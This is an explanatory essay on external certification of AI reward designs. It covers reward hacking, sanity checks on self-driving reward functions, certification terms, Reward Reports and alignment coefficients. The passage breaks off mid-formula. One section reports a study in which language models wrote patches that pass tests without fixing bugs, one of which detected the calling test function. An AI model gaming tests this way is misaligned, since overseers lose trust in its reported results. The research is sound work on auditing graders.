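# External Certification of AI Reward Designs and Tests

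## What a reward design is, and what certifying one would mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule called the reward function scores the result as a number, and training changes the system so that it does more of what scored well. The reward design is the choice of what to score and how heavily to weight it. People make that choice, usually at the company that builds the system, and a wrong choice does damage even when everything built on it works as intended.

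With external certification, an independent body would issue a formal statement supporting the choice of reward design. Outside assessors already examine consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains. Whether they could also assess an AI system's objective depends on what a reward is and what a certificate usually states.

### Training by reward

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) explains reinforcement learning with an imaginary video app. The user watches each video to the end or swipes to the next one, and the app chooses what to show next based on what this user has watched and skipped. An engineer could write the rule for choosing by hand, such as showing recent videos on whatever topic the user most often finishes. That would get dull, and the app would never discover a topic the user likes but has not yet met. With reinforcement learning,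 the engineer specifies a reward instead of a rule, and total watch time is the natural choice. The algorithm then tries videos, counts the minutes watched, and revises its rule for choosing (its policy) toward whatever brings more minutes.

The arithmetic is simple. In the notation of Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, the system at step $t$ is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and arrives in a new state $s_{t+1}$. The reward function $R$ maps those three to a number. The return $G$ of a whole run $\tau$, which ends in state $s_T$, adds up the rewards of its steps:

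$$G(\tau) = R(s_1, a_1, s_2) + R(s_2, a_2, s_3) + \dots + R(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}, s_T)$$

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Many designers discount later rewards by a constant factor per step, so a reward now counts for more than the same reward next week. Control engineers usually write the same quantity as a cost to minimise, which only reverses the sign.

Suppose someone opens the app to find out how to fix a dripping tap. One policy shows a clear two-minute repair video, and the user stops watching and fixes the tap, so $G = 2$. Another shows six five-minute clips that each almost answer the question, so $G = 30$. The second policy scores fifteen times higher on the only measure used in training, and a stronger learning algorithm would find it more reliably. Knox and colleagues write that a perfect optimiser "is only as good as the performance metric it is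 optimizing." If the app's users would rank the two policies the other way round, the reward is mis-designed, and better engineering downstream makes the outcome worse.

### Where the score comes from

Watch time is a direct measurement. A hand-written reward can also combine several measurements, such as lane position and fuel use for a self-driving car. Hand-written rewards work when the designer can measure roughly what matters. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer to a medical question, so the developers of language models derived the reward from human judgments. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its prediction becomes the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the change as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models.

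A learned reward model is harder for an outsider to judge than a formula, because its objective depends on millions of numerical weights and on the raters' opinions. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained that developers called these models central to performance but published very little about how they trained or evaluated them.

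Where a task has a checkable answer, developers can replace the raters with a grader, a program that might run tests on a piece of code or compare a result with a known solution. As *RubricHub* (2026) notes, this needs a clear ground truth, which open-ended tasks lack. For those, developers now write rubrics and have another language model mark the answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula. Each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, which is negative for things the answer should avoid, and the grading model returns $V_j = 1$ if the answer meets the criterion and $0$ if it does not. The reward is $\sum_j w_j V_j$ divided by the sum of the positive weights, so a flawless answer earns 1.

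Somebody has to pick those weights. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a project that trains a language model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent, mixes two scores. A model judge marks each prediction from 5 to 25 on a rubric, and for some of the data a rule-based check gives 0 or 25. The developers combine the scores at nine to one in favour of the judge. If that ratio is a weighted average, a prediction that gets 20 from the judge but fails the check totals 18, while one that gets 15 and passes totals 16, so training favours the prediction that failed. At equal weights the totals would be 10 and 20, and training would favour the other. The developers included the rubric because it captures several dimensions of quality and the check because it guards against gaming, but testing the code would not show that nine to one is the right ratio.

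### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot whose designers want a tidy home and reward it for minimising visible clutter. The robot may learn to push things under tables and into the wrong cupboards. This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly by a route the designer did not intend. It is closely related to Goodhart's law, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes as people's tendency to optimise a metric, once it becomes a compliance target, instead of the outcome it stands for. The law applies to companies as well as algorithms, so a developer that must pass a fixed and known audit has a reason to train for that audit.

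Graders made of tests can also be gamed. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs with tests attached, and asked language models for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch against the reference fix. For 22.4% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference; the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%. Some of those differences are minor, and the figures fall to 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only inputs that the bug report describes. Others are plain cheating. One patch checked which function had called it and changed its behaviour inside the two test functions. The gap between the two models matters for certifying graders because a test suite that withstands one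 model may fail against the next.

Rajan also found evidence of this outside the laboratory, in 873 examples used to train an open coding model. The model's developers had kept each example because its patch passed the tests, but a language model that reviewed the patches judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes.

Training can still work when the grader makes many errors, though. Plesner and colleagues trained small language models on medical, legal and financial questions with graders of very different price and quality, then used three expensive frontier models as reference judges to score the results. One cheap grader, picked in hindsight, came within about one point in a hundred of the best available on average, at roughly 1% of the reference judges' grading cost. With one weak grader, however, the smallest model ended up well below where it had started. The training graders and the reference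 judges all applied the same rubrics, so the experiment shows what can happen when a grader misreads a rubric but doesn't test rubrics that reward the wrong things.

### Building it right, and building the right thing

Engineers have long described that difference as one between verification and validity. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gloss verification as "Did I build the system right?" and validity as "Did I build the right system?" A verification result shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, the behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$. The result can be correct and the system still bad, either because $\phi$ is false in the real world or because $\psi$ was a mistake. Their example of a mistaken $\psi$ is a robot vacuum cleaner that is instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible and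 can empty its own container. It meets its requirement perfectly by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have been about the cleanliness of the floor.

Russell and colleagues think $\psi$ itself cannot be verified, at least not by proof, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

For the video app, an engineer can verify that the app counts minutes correctly and that training raises them. Whether minutes are the right thing to raise is a validation question, and objective appropriateness depends on the answer. Methods for answering it are underdeveloped. When Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure a reward's fit with the interests of the people it affects, they found none. By their informal account, common practice is to train a system, watch it, and think about which part of the reward might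 be causing whatever looks bad. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no comprehensive validation framework except the eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues had devised, which a person must apply by hand.

### What a certificate states

The standard reference for certification terms is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from the two main international standards organisations. Conformity assessment, the umbrella term, means demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. An audit gathers information about the object and objectively evaluates how far it fulfils them. Certification is the resulting statement when it is issued by a third party, meaning someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. A company that vouches for its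 own product issues a declaration, even if it hires a consultant who works under its control. Everyday usage is looser, and "certifier" commonly means any outside body, public or private, that issues a statement of conformity.

Accreditation is a third party's statement that a certifier is competent and impartial. UKAS, the British accreditation body, has been assessing firms that want to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI.

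Certification depends on a "specified requirement", which ISO/IEC define as a "need or expectation that is stated". A certifier can therefore attest that a reward design is appropriate only if somebody has stated, before the audit begins, what an appropriate one would be, and for AI that has mostly not happened. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) looked at early drafts of AI management and governance standards. Some deliberately left the meaning of "responsible" open, while others defined it in detail that did not necessarily match what governments or the public wanted. The paper also warned that people often mistake management-system certificates, which cover how an organisation makes and carries out decisions, for product certificates. A video company could hold a valid management certificate and still reward its algorithm for watch time.

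This is why most certification is verification. The certifier checks a thing against a stated requirement and takes the requirement as given. ISO/IEC also include "validation" in conformity assessment, but they use the word more narrowly, to mean confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. This too relies on evidence that the object meets specified requirements. Financial auditors call the resulting problem the expectations gap, the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor's mandate covers.

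A legislature could close part of the gap by setting requirements for objectives. If a law forbade apps from rewarding watch time among children, a certifier with access to the training code could check compliance with little philosophical judgement, because the legislature would already have decided what is appropriate. Brundage and colleagues likewise treat auditing and standard-setting as separate jobs.

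### Checking, answering and paying

An outside body can "take responsibility" for a reward design in three senses. It might check the design itself by reading the reward function, attacking the grader and interviewing the staff. It might publicly put its name to the judgement, so that its reputation or licence suffers if the judgement is bad. Or it might compensate people whom the system harms.

A party can easily do one of these without the others. A consultant may do all the checking without ever being publicly named. A certifier may sign a statement and owe nothing to anyone who relied on it. According to ISO/IEC, the assurance in such a statement does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees, so who pays depends on contracts and local law. Brundage and colleagues add that a favourable audit could help clear a developer in court by showing that it followed best practice.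 If that happens and the auditor owes nothing either, certification has reduced what the designer pays, and no one else covers the difference.

*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the United States telecommunications agency NTIA, places the burden of proving that a system performs as claimed, and in a trustworthy manner, on those who release it. Independent certification is one way to meet that burden.

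### Who should judge the objective

Can an independent body check that a reward design is appropriate for the people it affects, answer for that judgement, and bear the consequences when it is wrong? Two intuitions about this conflict.

One argument for external certification is that designers should not judge their own objectives. Brundage and colleagues describe a conflict of interest at the leading AI companies, which compete on capability and speed while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. Many of the effects a reward leaves out also fall on people who have no say in its design. Knox and colleagues argue that a self-driving car's reward ought to reflect the interests of pedestrians, cyclists and local residents, among others. Gilbert and colleagues make the strongest claim, that the choice of reward "often amounts to a decision of public policy". They propose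 documents called Reward Reports so that authorities can see what a system optimises and judge whether it is appropriate.

The other intuition is that outsiders lack both the knowledge and the authority. The designer knows the domain and which alternatives failed, while most outside assessors of AI still work from public information. The lack of a method for judging rewards hampers outsiders at least as much as the designer. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group argued that only governments, not standards bodies, have the legitimacy to decide what AI should aim at, but that governments have too few people who understand both AI and certification. NTIA also records an objection from several commenters that requiring approval before release could protect large incumbents against new entrants.

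The intuition about designers concerns their motives, and the one about outsiders concerns their competence and mandate, so accepting one is no reason to reject the other. Someone who accepts both will probably want to divide the work, with one body stating the objective, another checking the design against it, and the law deciding who pays. Real regimes divide it in very different ways. To understand any of them, one has to know what the reviewer checked, against whose standard and with what access, and who was accountable for the result when it was wrong.

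## Checking the reward functions of self-driving cars

Anyone with access to a reward function can calculate the total reward it gives for a good trip and for a bad one. Knox and colleagues did this for reward functions used in research on self-driving cars, in a review that first appeared in 2021 and was revised in 2022. Their eight sanity checks, most of which need little more than arithmetic, revealed flaws in nearly all the reward functions they examined. The review is still the clearest demonstration of what an outsider can find by reading a reward function.

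### Nineteen papers and a round of letters

The reviewers collected every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for driving at the top robotics and machine learning venues, and added some from respected venues on driving. From these 19 papers, they arbitrarily chose ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. For the other nine, the reviewers wrote to the researchers for the missing details. A reader with only the published papers could not have repeated most of the analysis.

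The reviewers set their own standard and supported it with textbook advice and American crash statistics. Four of the five reviewers worked at Bosch, an engineering company that supplies carmakers. The reviewers had no power over the teams whose work they reviewed, and a team whose reward function failed did not have to correct it. The reviewers themselves risked only their reputations.

All 19 papers describe research prototypes, and one of the ten was for a racing video game. The results are good evidence of how researchers wrote rewards at the time, but they are only weakly informative about cars that carry passengers.

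### Paying for the manner of driving

Most of the value of a long drive comes at the end, when the passenger arrives, and a learning algorithm that gets no score until then has little to learn from. Designers therefore add points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, a practice called reward shaping. The first check is whether the reward function includes such points and, if so, whether there is a good argument that they do no harm.

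Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded driving heuristics as well as outcomes, and thought two more were arguable. Some papers gave points for overtaking or for keeping a larger distance from other cars. Others took points off for leaving the centre of the lane, turning the wheel or changing lanes. These rules are mostly sensible, but a good driver would sometimes break them. For example, a penalty for changing lanes counts against a car that moves over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. The racing-game team saw in its own results that its cars missed the best line through the bends because the reward function rewarded them for staying in the middle of the track.

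There are safe ways to shape a reward. The best-known method gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, such as its closeness to the destination, and pays for changes in that number:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole trip the $\Phi$ terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the trip began. Without discounting, a car that drives in a circle gains nothing from these terms, because they add up to zero. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that in tasks without an end point, this kind of shaping never changes how two ways of driving rank, provided that both start from the same conditions.

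Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping. None separated the hints from the goal or discussed a guarantee of this kind. The practice has continued. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, lists deviation from the lane centre among the most frequently used reward terms.

### A crash against a parked car

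People find it hard to give a trip a number but often easy to say which of two trips was better. The second check uses this. The reviewer picks two trips, A and B, that people would rank the same way, works out the return $G$ of each, and sees whether the numbers agree:

$$A \text{ is worse than } B \iff G(A) < G(B)$$

Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presumed that any appropriate set of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions (in the tenth task, a collision appeared impossible), and seven of the nine gave the drive that ended in a crash a higher score.

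One of the seven reward functions came from the paper that introduced CARLA. Knox and colleagues report that it gave one point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained, and subtracted 2 points for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 for wrecking the car. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that reaches 60 km/h, then leaves its lane completely and crashes halfway, collects $500 + 3 - 2 = 501$ points, while a parked car collects none.

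Such a reward does not encourage a car to seek a crash when it can arrive safely, because a safe arrival scores 1,003. The problem arises when the car can go faster, or go at all, only by risking a crash. The third check measures how high that risk can be before the reward no longer favors attempting the trip.

### How many crashes a reward allows

Suppose that a car either completes its trip, with probability $p$, or crashes halfway. For some value of $p$ the reward function scores this gamble exactly as high as staying parked:

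$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

That value is the indifference point. If the car is any less reliable, the reward ranks parking higher; if it is more reliable, driving wins. To make the number easier to judge, Knox and colleagues convert it into a distance. For every crash there are $p/(1-p)$ completed trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash, so

$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

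Take a 10 km trip on which success scores 100, parking scores 0, and a crash halfway scores the 50 points earned so far minus a penalty of 200. Then

$$0 = 100p + (1-p)(50 - 200) = 250p - 150$$

so $p = 0.6$, and the distance is $(0.6/0.4 + 0.5) \times 10 = 20$ km. A penalty worth two whole trips may look strict to the person who writes it, but this reward accepts one crash every 20 km.

Now suppose that the public wants no more than one crash per 1,000,000 km. That is 100,000 trip lengths, so $p/(1-p)$ must be 99,999.5. With a penalty of $C$, the indifference equation becomes $100p = (1-p)(C-50)$, which gives

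$$C = 100 \times 99{,}999.5 + 50 = 10{,}000{,}000$$

The penalty has to be 50,000 times larger. When parking scores zero, a shortcut is to convert the penalty to a driving distance by dividing it by the points earned per kilometre. This reward gives 10 points per kilometre, so a penalty of 200 equals the points earned over 20 km, and a penalty of 10,000,000 equals those earned over a million km.

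Two of the nine reward functions had ranked the parked car above the crash, and the third check found them wanting too. One, for crossing an intersection, gave 1 point for getting across and took off 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each time step. It accepted one collision every 0.11 km. The other, for driving among pedestrians, had a collision penalty that began at 500 and rose with the square of the speed, and it still accepted one every 1.02 km. (The return printed for a crash in that second calculation, −515.71, leaves out the speed term. The formula gives about −2,342, and the published distance is correct.)

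For comparison, the reviewers estimated the crash rate of legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the crash rate for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often would be acceptable. The distances are rough because the reviewers had to assume some trip lengths and speeds, and the two trips above are only about 20 and 40 metres long. Even with a tenfold error in any of the distances, all nine reward functions would still accept driving more dangerous than a drunk teenager's.

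A more recent reward does little better on this test. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the car earns 25 points for arriving, loses 10 for hitting another vehicle, and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If we count only these end-of-trip scores and give a parked car zero, $p/(1-p)$ for pedestrians is $15/25$, and a car that has one such collision every 1.1 trips scores as well as a parked one. Points for progress along the way would make the reward even more lenient. Safe reinforcement learning usually adds a separate limit on risk during training, so this figure describes the reward, not the trained car. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) instead cancels everything the car earned in the 3.2 seconds surrounding a collision and replaces it with −5. Within that window, a crash always scores below standing still.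 Over a whole trip, the collision rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked still depends on how many points ordinary driving earns.

### Loopholes, gaps and trial and error

The fourth check starts from a trained system. If the car keeps doing something undesirable, the reviewer scores a trip that contains the behaviour and a version of the same trip changed only enough to remove it. If the worse trip scores higher, the reward has a loophole. The standard example is a car that circles forever to collect points for progress. Knox and colleagues saw no loophole this blatant in the driving papers, and suspected that the designers had found and patched such loopholes during tuning.

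The next check is for missing attributes, since a reward function doesn't account for anything it leaves out. The reviewers listed eight things that a driving reward should cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on the world outside the car. They judged that all ten rewards lacked at least one of these, though they acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. A reward can also include redundant attributes. For example, one that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts the same damage twice.

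The journal version treats failure on any of the checks so far, except redundancy, as a flaw in the reward. Redundancy is only a warning sign, as are an incomplete description of the problem and trial-and-error design, the common practice of training a system, watching it and adjusting the reward. All eight teams that told the reviewers how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error. This risks overfitting, because the designers tune the weights until one algorithm behaves well after a certain amount of training on certain roads, and nobody knows what behavior the same weights will produce under other conditions. The reviewers do accept trial and error for shaping rewards that are kept separate from the goal, and for cases where watching the car changes the designer's mind about what good driving is.

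Some teams still tune reward weights by hand. The weights in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026), which trains cars to cross an intersection together, came from "preliminary empirical tuning across repeated training runs", with priority for avoiding collisions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests automated methods in which a language model writes a reward, a robot trains on it in simulation, and the model revises the reward based on the results. On two simulated tasks, walking and crawling with a humanoid robot, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the human raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, an outsider who saw only the scores would have passed a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with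 over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### Whether large penalties stop learning

Designers reply to the indifference test that, in practice, a car needs a mild crash penalty to learn to drive. Early in training, the car crashes constantly. If each crash deducts ten million points, training may settle on staying parked, which does score better than the car's current driving, and the car never improves.

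*DriveMind* (2025), which compares a new driving system with older reward designs, provides some evidence for the reply. One older design only deducted a point for each collision, and its cars hardly moved. But that design did not reward progress, so standing still was the best policy whatever the size of the penalty. A more relevant design also rewarded smooth forward driving. Its large safety penalties outweighed the other terms, and the cars drove comfortably but often too cautiously.

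Knox and colleagues answer that the reply confuses the true reward with the penalty that best gets a beginner to practise. The true reward describes the task, including how much risk people will tolerate, and should not depend on how well the car currently drives. The practice penalty would have to rise as the car improved. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or openly declaring the lenient penalty as temporary shaping and raising it in stages to its true value, so that the car ends up optimising the real objective.

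The answer is sound in principle, but they had not shown that it works and left that to later research. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) gives a partial demonstration using a different approach. Its reward uses a vision-language model, which interprets camera images, to score how safe each moment looks. Cars trained on it learned to drive safely even with the collision penalty set to zero, as long as they earned nothing after a crash. An outsider who checked only the penalty would have expected a reckless car, so a certifier would need to see the stated objective, the reward used in training, and how the two relate.

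### What the checks leave open

When nearly everyone agrees about a pair of trips, it hardly matters whose preferences the reviewer uses, but most choices in driving are less clear. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops exactly halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. The two make equal progress on average. The reviewers prefer the one that cancels, but a passenger who could easily walk the second half might not. Knox and colleagues also point out that values and driving culture differ between regions, so the ideal reward might differ even for the same car. The checks require a human standard but don't show how to choose one. The drunk teenager is itself a rough marker, picked because American society forbids drunk driving and allows sixteen-year-olds to drive.

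The checks also can't rank two rewards that both pass. One might handle fuel and comfort far better than the other, and no pair of trips on the reviewer's list would show it.

Learned reward models are also difficult to check. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate one without already knowing the right answer, and they consider blind trust unacceptable where safety is at stake. Every check except the one for trial-and-error design can still give partial evidence about a learned model. For example, an outsider can use a neural network reward model to score a parked car and a crash, then compare the two scores. Missing or redundant attributes are much harder to find when the reward has no list of attributes.

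### Measuring the fit

Since 2025 researchers have begun to supply the missing measure of how well a reward fits people's interests. Muslimani and colleagues propose a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A stakeholder ranks a set of trips, or mixtures of them such as "arrives nine times in ten and crashes once". The reward function ranks the same set, and the coefficient measures how well the rankings agree:

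$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ counts the pairs that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and $Q$ counts the pairs they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ counts those that tie only for the person. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for perfect agreement. In the driving example, a safe arrival earns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes once in ten trips averages 4, so the reward function ranks it above parking, but most people would rank parking higher. The other five of the six pairs agree, so the score is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$.

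The coefficient improves on earlier measures, which either needed a known correct reward for comparison or gave only a yes or a no. Its weakness as a basis for a certificate is that whoever chooses the trips largely determines the score. In the 10 km example, the reward with the penalty of 200 ranks success above parking and parking above a crash, so it scores a perfect 1 on those three trips even though it accepts a crash every 20 km. If the stakeholder also ranks a car that crashes about once per 10,000 km, and puts it below parking, the score drops to 0.67. A reward that accepted one crash per 9,000 km would also score 0.67, because the coefficient counts reversed pairs and ignores how badly the reward gets them wrong.

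The coefficient does help designers. In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid game. They picked the one that trained the better player 65% of the time unaided and 93% of the time when they could see the coefficient. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon landing. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designers had seen the coefficient and in 20% when they had not. Both studies are small, and neither consulted anyone affected by the system. The preferences came from the game's own scoring rule in one and from one of the researchers in the other. The 2026 paper also trains reward models to maximise the coefficient directly. That may produce better rewards, but once a developer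 has trained on the coefficient, it can serve as independent evidence only if the certifier collects new preferences.

The coefficient also needs a fair amount of data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on a racing game, found that the coefficient reliably predicted which trained drivers people would like only after the number of collected preferences passed a threshold. The project had 400 preferences for that analysis but had gathered only ten per round in its main experiments, too few for the coefficient to be much use.

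Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, aim to get the reward right at the design stage. The designer keeps asking why each goal matters until only fundamental ones remain ("avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time"), then finds something measurable for each. To set the weights, the designer asks somebody to choose between invented trips. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining weightings, so only a few questions are needed. This would give an outside reviewer a record that traces every term to a goal and every weight to an answer. The method does not protect against a poor measurement. In their illustration, peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stands in for collisions, but a heavy car may register no more of either when it hits a cyclist than when it brakes hard. They also leave open whether a human expert or an algorithm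 answers the questions.

Disagreement between people may limit what an outside body can certify. In the humanoid and robot-arm experiments of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters agreed closely on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but much less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). These figures are tentative because there were only two raters, both of whom helped write the paper. Still, they suggest that an outside body could more easily defend a verdict on whether a car arrived safely than one on whether it drove considerately.

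### Testing the driver instead of the reward

An independent body could also ignore the reward and test how the car drives. *Admission Certification for Digital Pilots in Public Traffic*, by Nessler, Fischer and colleagues, proposes a procedure for this. Three of the eleven authors worked at TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company. They would certify a "digital pilot", software that drives without a safety driver, for one limited use at a time, such as a shuttle running back and forth on one rural route.

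The procedure has five steps. First, the pilot drives through simulated scenarios, which the testers generate at random so that nobody can train for the test. It fails if it is legally to blame for an accident. It then repeats some scenarios with a real vehicle on a test site, to show that it reacts there as it did in simulation. Next, experts audit its internal design and training and decide whether it may go on to field tests on public roads under human supervision. After the field tests, experts carry out a second audit, in which they compare the results with what they expected from the first audit and issue or refuse the certificate.

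The checks rely mostly on simulation because real driving is too slow. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Showing that it is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or about five centuries for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Nessler and colleagues would simulate those miles and concentrate on the critical moments. The results then depend on how closely the simulator resembles the road, which they rely on auditors to judge case by case.

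The proposal gives outsiders much deeper access than Knox and colleagues had. It covers seven dimensions, including security, functional correctness, explainability and accountability, but no step requires anyone to ask whether the reward function is appropriate. Auditors may come across the reward function when they examine the training. They test functional correctness against metrics that someone else defined in advance, and lawmakers are left to set the safety target.

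That target is not obvious, because two defensible standards differ by a factor of about 25. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all the effects of driving in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 10 km trip is worth $20 to everyone it affects, a reward in dollars breaks even at one death per 580,000 trips, or 5.8 million km. The human rate quoted above equals one death per 148 million km. An auditor cannot use simulated miles or technical skill to determine which standard is right.

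Nessler and colleagues do not discuss who would pay if a certified pilot killed someone. TÜV AUSTRIA also has a commercial interest in the idea, since its *Autonomous Driving* page advertises testing and inspection of automated vehicles. Parts of the procedure are already in use. Transport Journal reports that in a German project on driverless trucks, the testing company TÜV SÜD checks the simulations behind the safety case against real vehicles on a test site. TÜV SÜD describes itself there as a link between industry and the authorities, who will decide on approval.

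Software updates are a problem for any such certificate. Mileage statistics apply only to the software version that drove the miles, so they don't carry over to a retrained one. eMove360 reports that the TÜV Association, which represents testing companies, complained in a 2025 position paper that supervisory authorities lack access to software changes. A check of the reward function would take an afternoon of arithmetic and would carry over to the next version as long as the reward stayed the same, but it would not show whether that version had learned to drive.

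## Reward Reports: a proposal to open objectives to outside review

Knox and colleagues had to write to nine research teams for missing details before they could check ten driving rewards. In a February 2022 white paper for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Sarah Dean, Tom Zick and Nathan Lambert proposed a way to avoid such requests. They asked designers to keep a document called a Reward Report, which sets out what a system optimises and why its designers thought that appropriate. Gilbert and colleagues want third parties to be able to audit those choices and claimants to contest them in court.

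### Why review should start before deployment

A reviewer can judge a loan-screening system largely by its outputs, for example by counting how often it rejects good applicants from different groups. Gilbert and colleagues argue that in reinforcement learning the main risk comes earlier, from the specification, which is the designer's choices about what the system can observe, what it can do, what earns reward and how far ahead it plans.

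Each of these choices can cause problems even if the learning algorithm works perfectly. A self-driving car with too short a planning horizon may slam on the brakes just before every stop sign. One with too long a horizon may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for congestion miles ahead. A car that measures only its distance from other vehicles at a four-way stop will miss a pedestrian's gaze or a driver's wave. If one company's cars come to dominate a city, everyone else has to adapt to what those cars can detect, so the company in effect decides how the roads work.

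People also change their behaviour in response to a system, an effect the researchers call exogenous feedback. In *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) give the example of a news recommender that optimises for clicks, which leads editors to write clickbait headlines. Designers find such effects hard to predict, so systems need further review after deployment. Under the proposal, designers would therefore start a Reward Report before release and keep revising it afterwards.

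The contrast with other machine learning is limited, since a loan classifier also has an objective and the white paper extends Reward Reports to systems that developers retrain repeatedly. The case for reviewing objectives early is still strong, because the flaws that Knox and colleagues identified in crash penalties could be found from the formulas alone, without a road test.

### The six parts of a report

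In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues turned the outline into a template with questions under each heading and filled it in for four systems.

| Part | What the designer records | What a reviewer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | Find out who has to answer questions |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the metrics in the reward, other metrics to watch, and known cases of reward hacking | Compare the goal with the metrics that stand in for it |
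| Institutional interface | Affected groups, public bodies whose role the system takes over, and ways to contest its decisions | Look for affected groups missing from the list |
| Implementation | The reward formula, the reasons for its weights, and the data | Calculate the scores of good and bad outcomes |
| Evaluation | Tests before release, their limits, and the standards the system must meet | Repeat the tests and ask who set the standards |
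| System maintenance | The schedule for revising the report, events that force an early revision, and a changelog | Check whether the designer acted on known problems |

The white paper also requires designers to record the features and reward metrics they considered and rejected. With this record, a reviewer can ask not only whether the chosen reward is acceptable, but also whether the designer passed over a better one, and why. Gilbert and colleagues consider the record necessary for certification, but their template has no separate heading for it. The closest item is a request, under the results of tests, to compare alternative specifications "if applicable".

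Update triggers are events that require the designer to reopen the report ahead of schedule. One might be a safety metric crossing a threshold, or an audit demand from a group with the right to make one. These triggers would let outsiders start a review without waiting for the designer to agree that something is wrong.

The changelog records each change to the system, the reason for it, and what the designers learned, so a reviewer can see what the designers knew and when. It is the main difference between Reward Reports and earlier documentation such as model cards, which describe a trained model at one point in time.

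### A worked example: a motorway exit

The most detailed of the four reports describes a hypothetical system on a real road, the exit from California's Route 24 onto Telegraph Avenue, near the border of Oakland and Berkeley. A central controller sends speed and lane recommendations to self-driving cars, which smooth out stop-and-go waves in the traffic around them. Caltrans, the state transport department, runs it. At each step, a fifth of a second long, the controller earns

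$$r(t) = v_{\text{des}} - |v_{\text{des}} - v(t)| - \alpha \sum_i \max\left(h_{\max} - h_i(t),\, 0\right)$$

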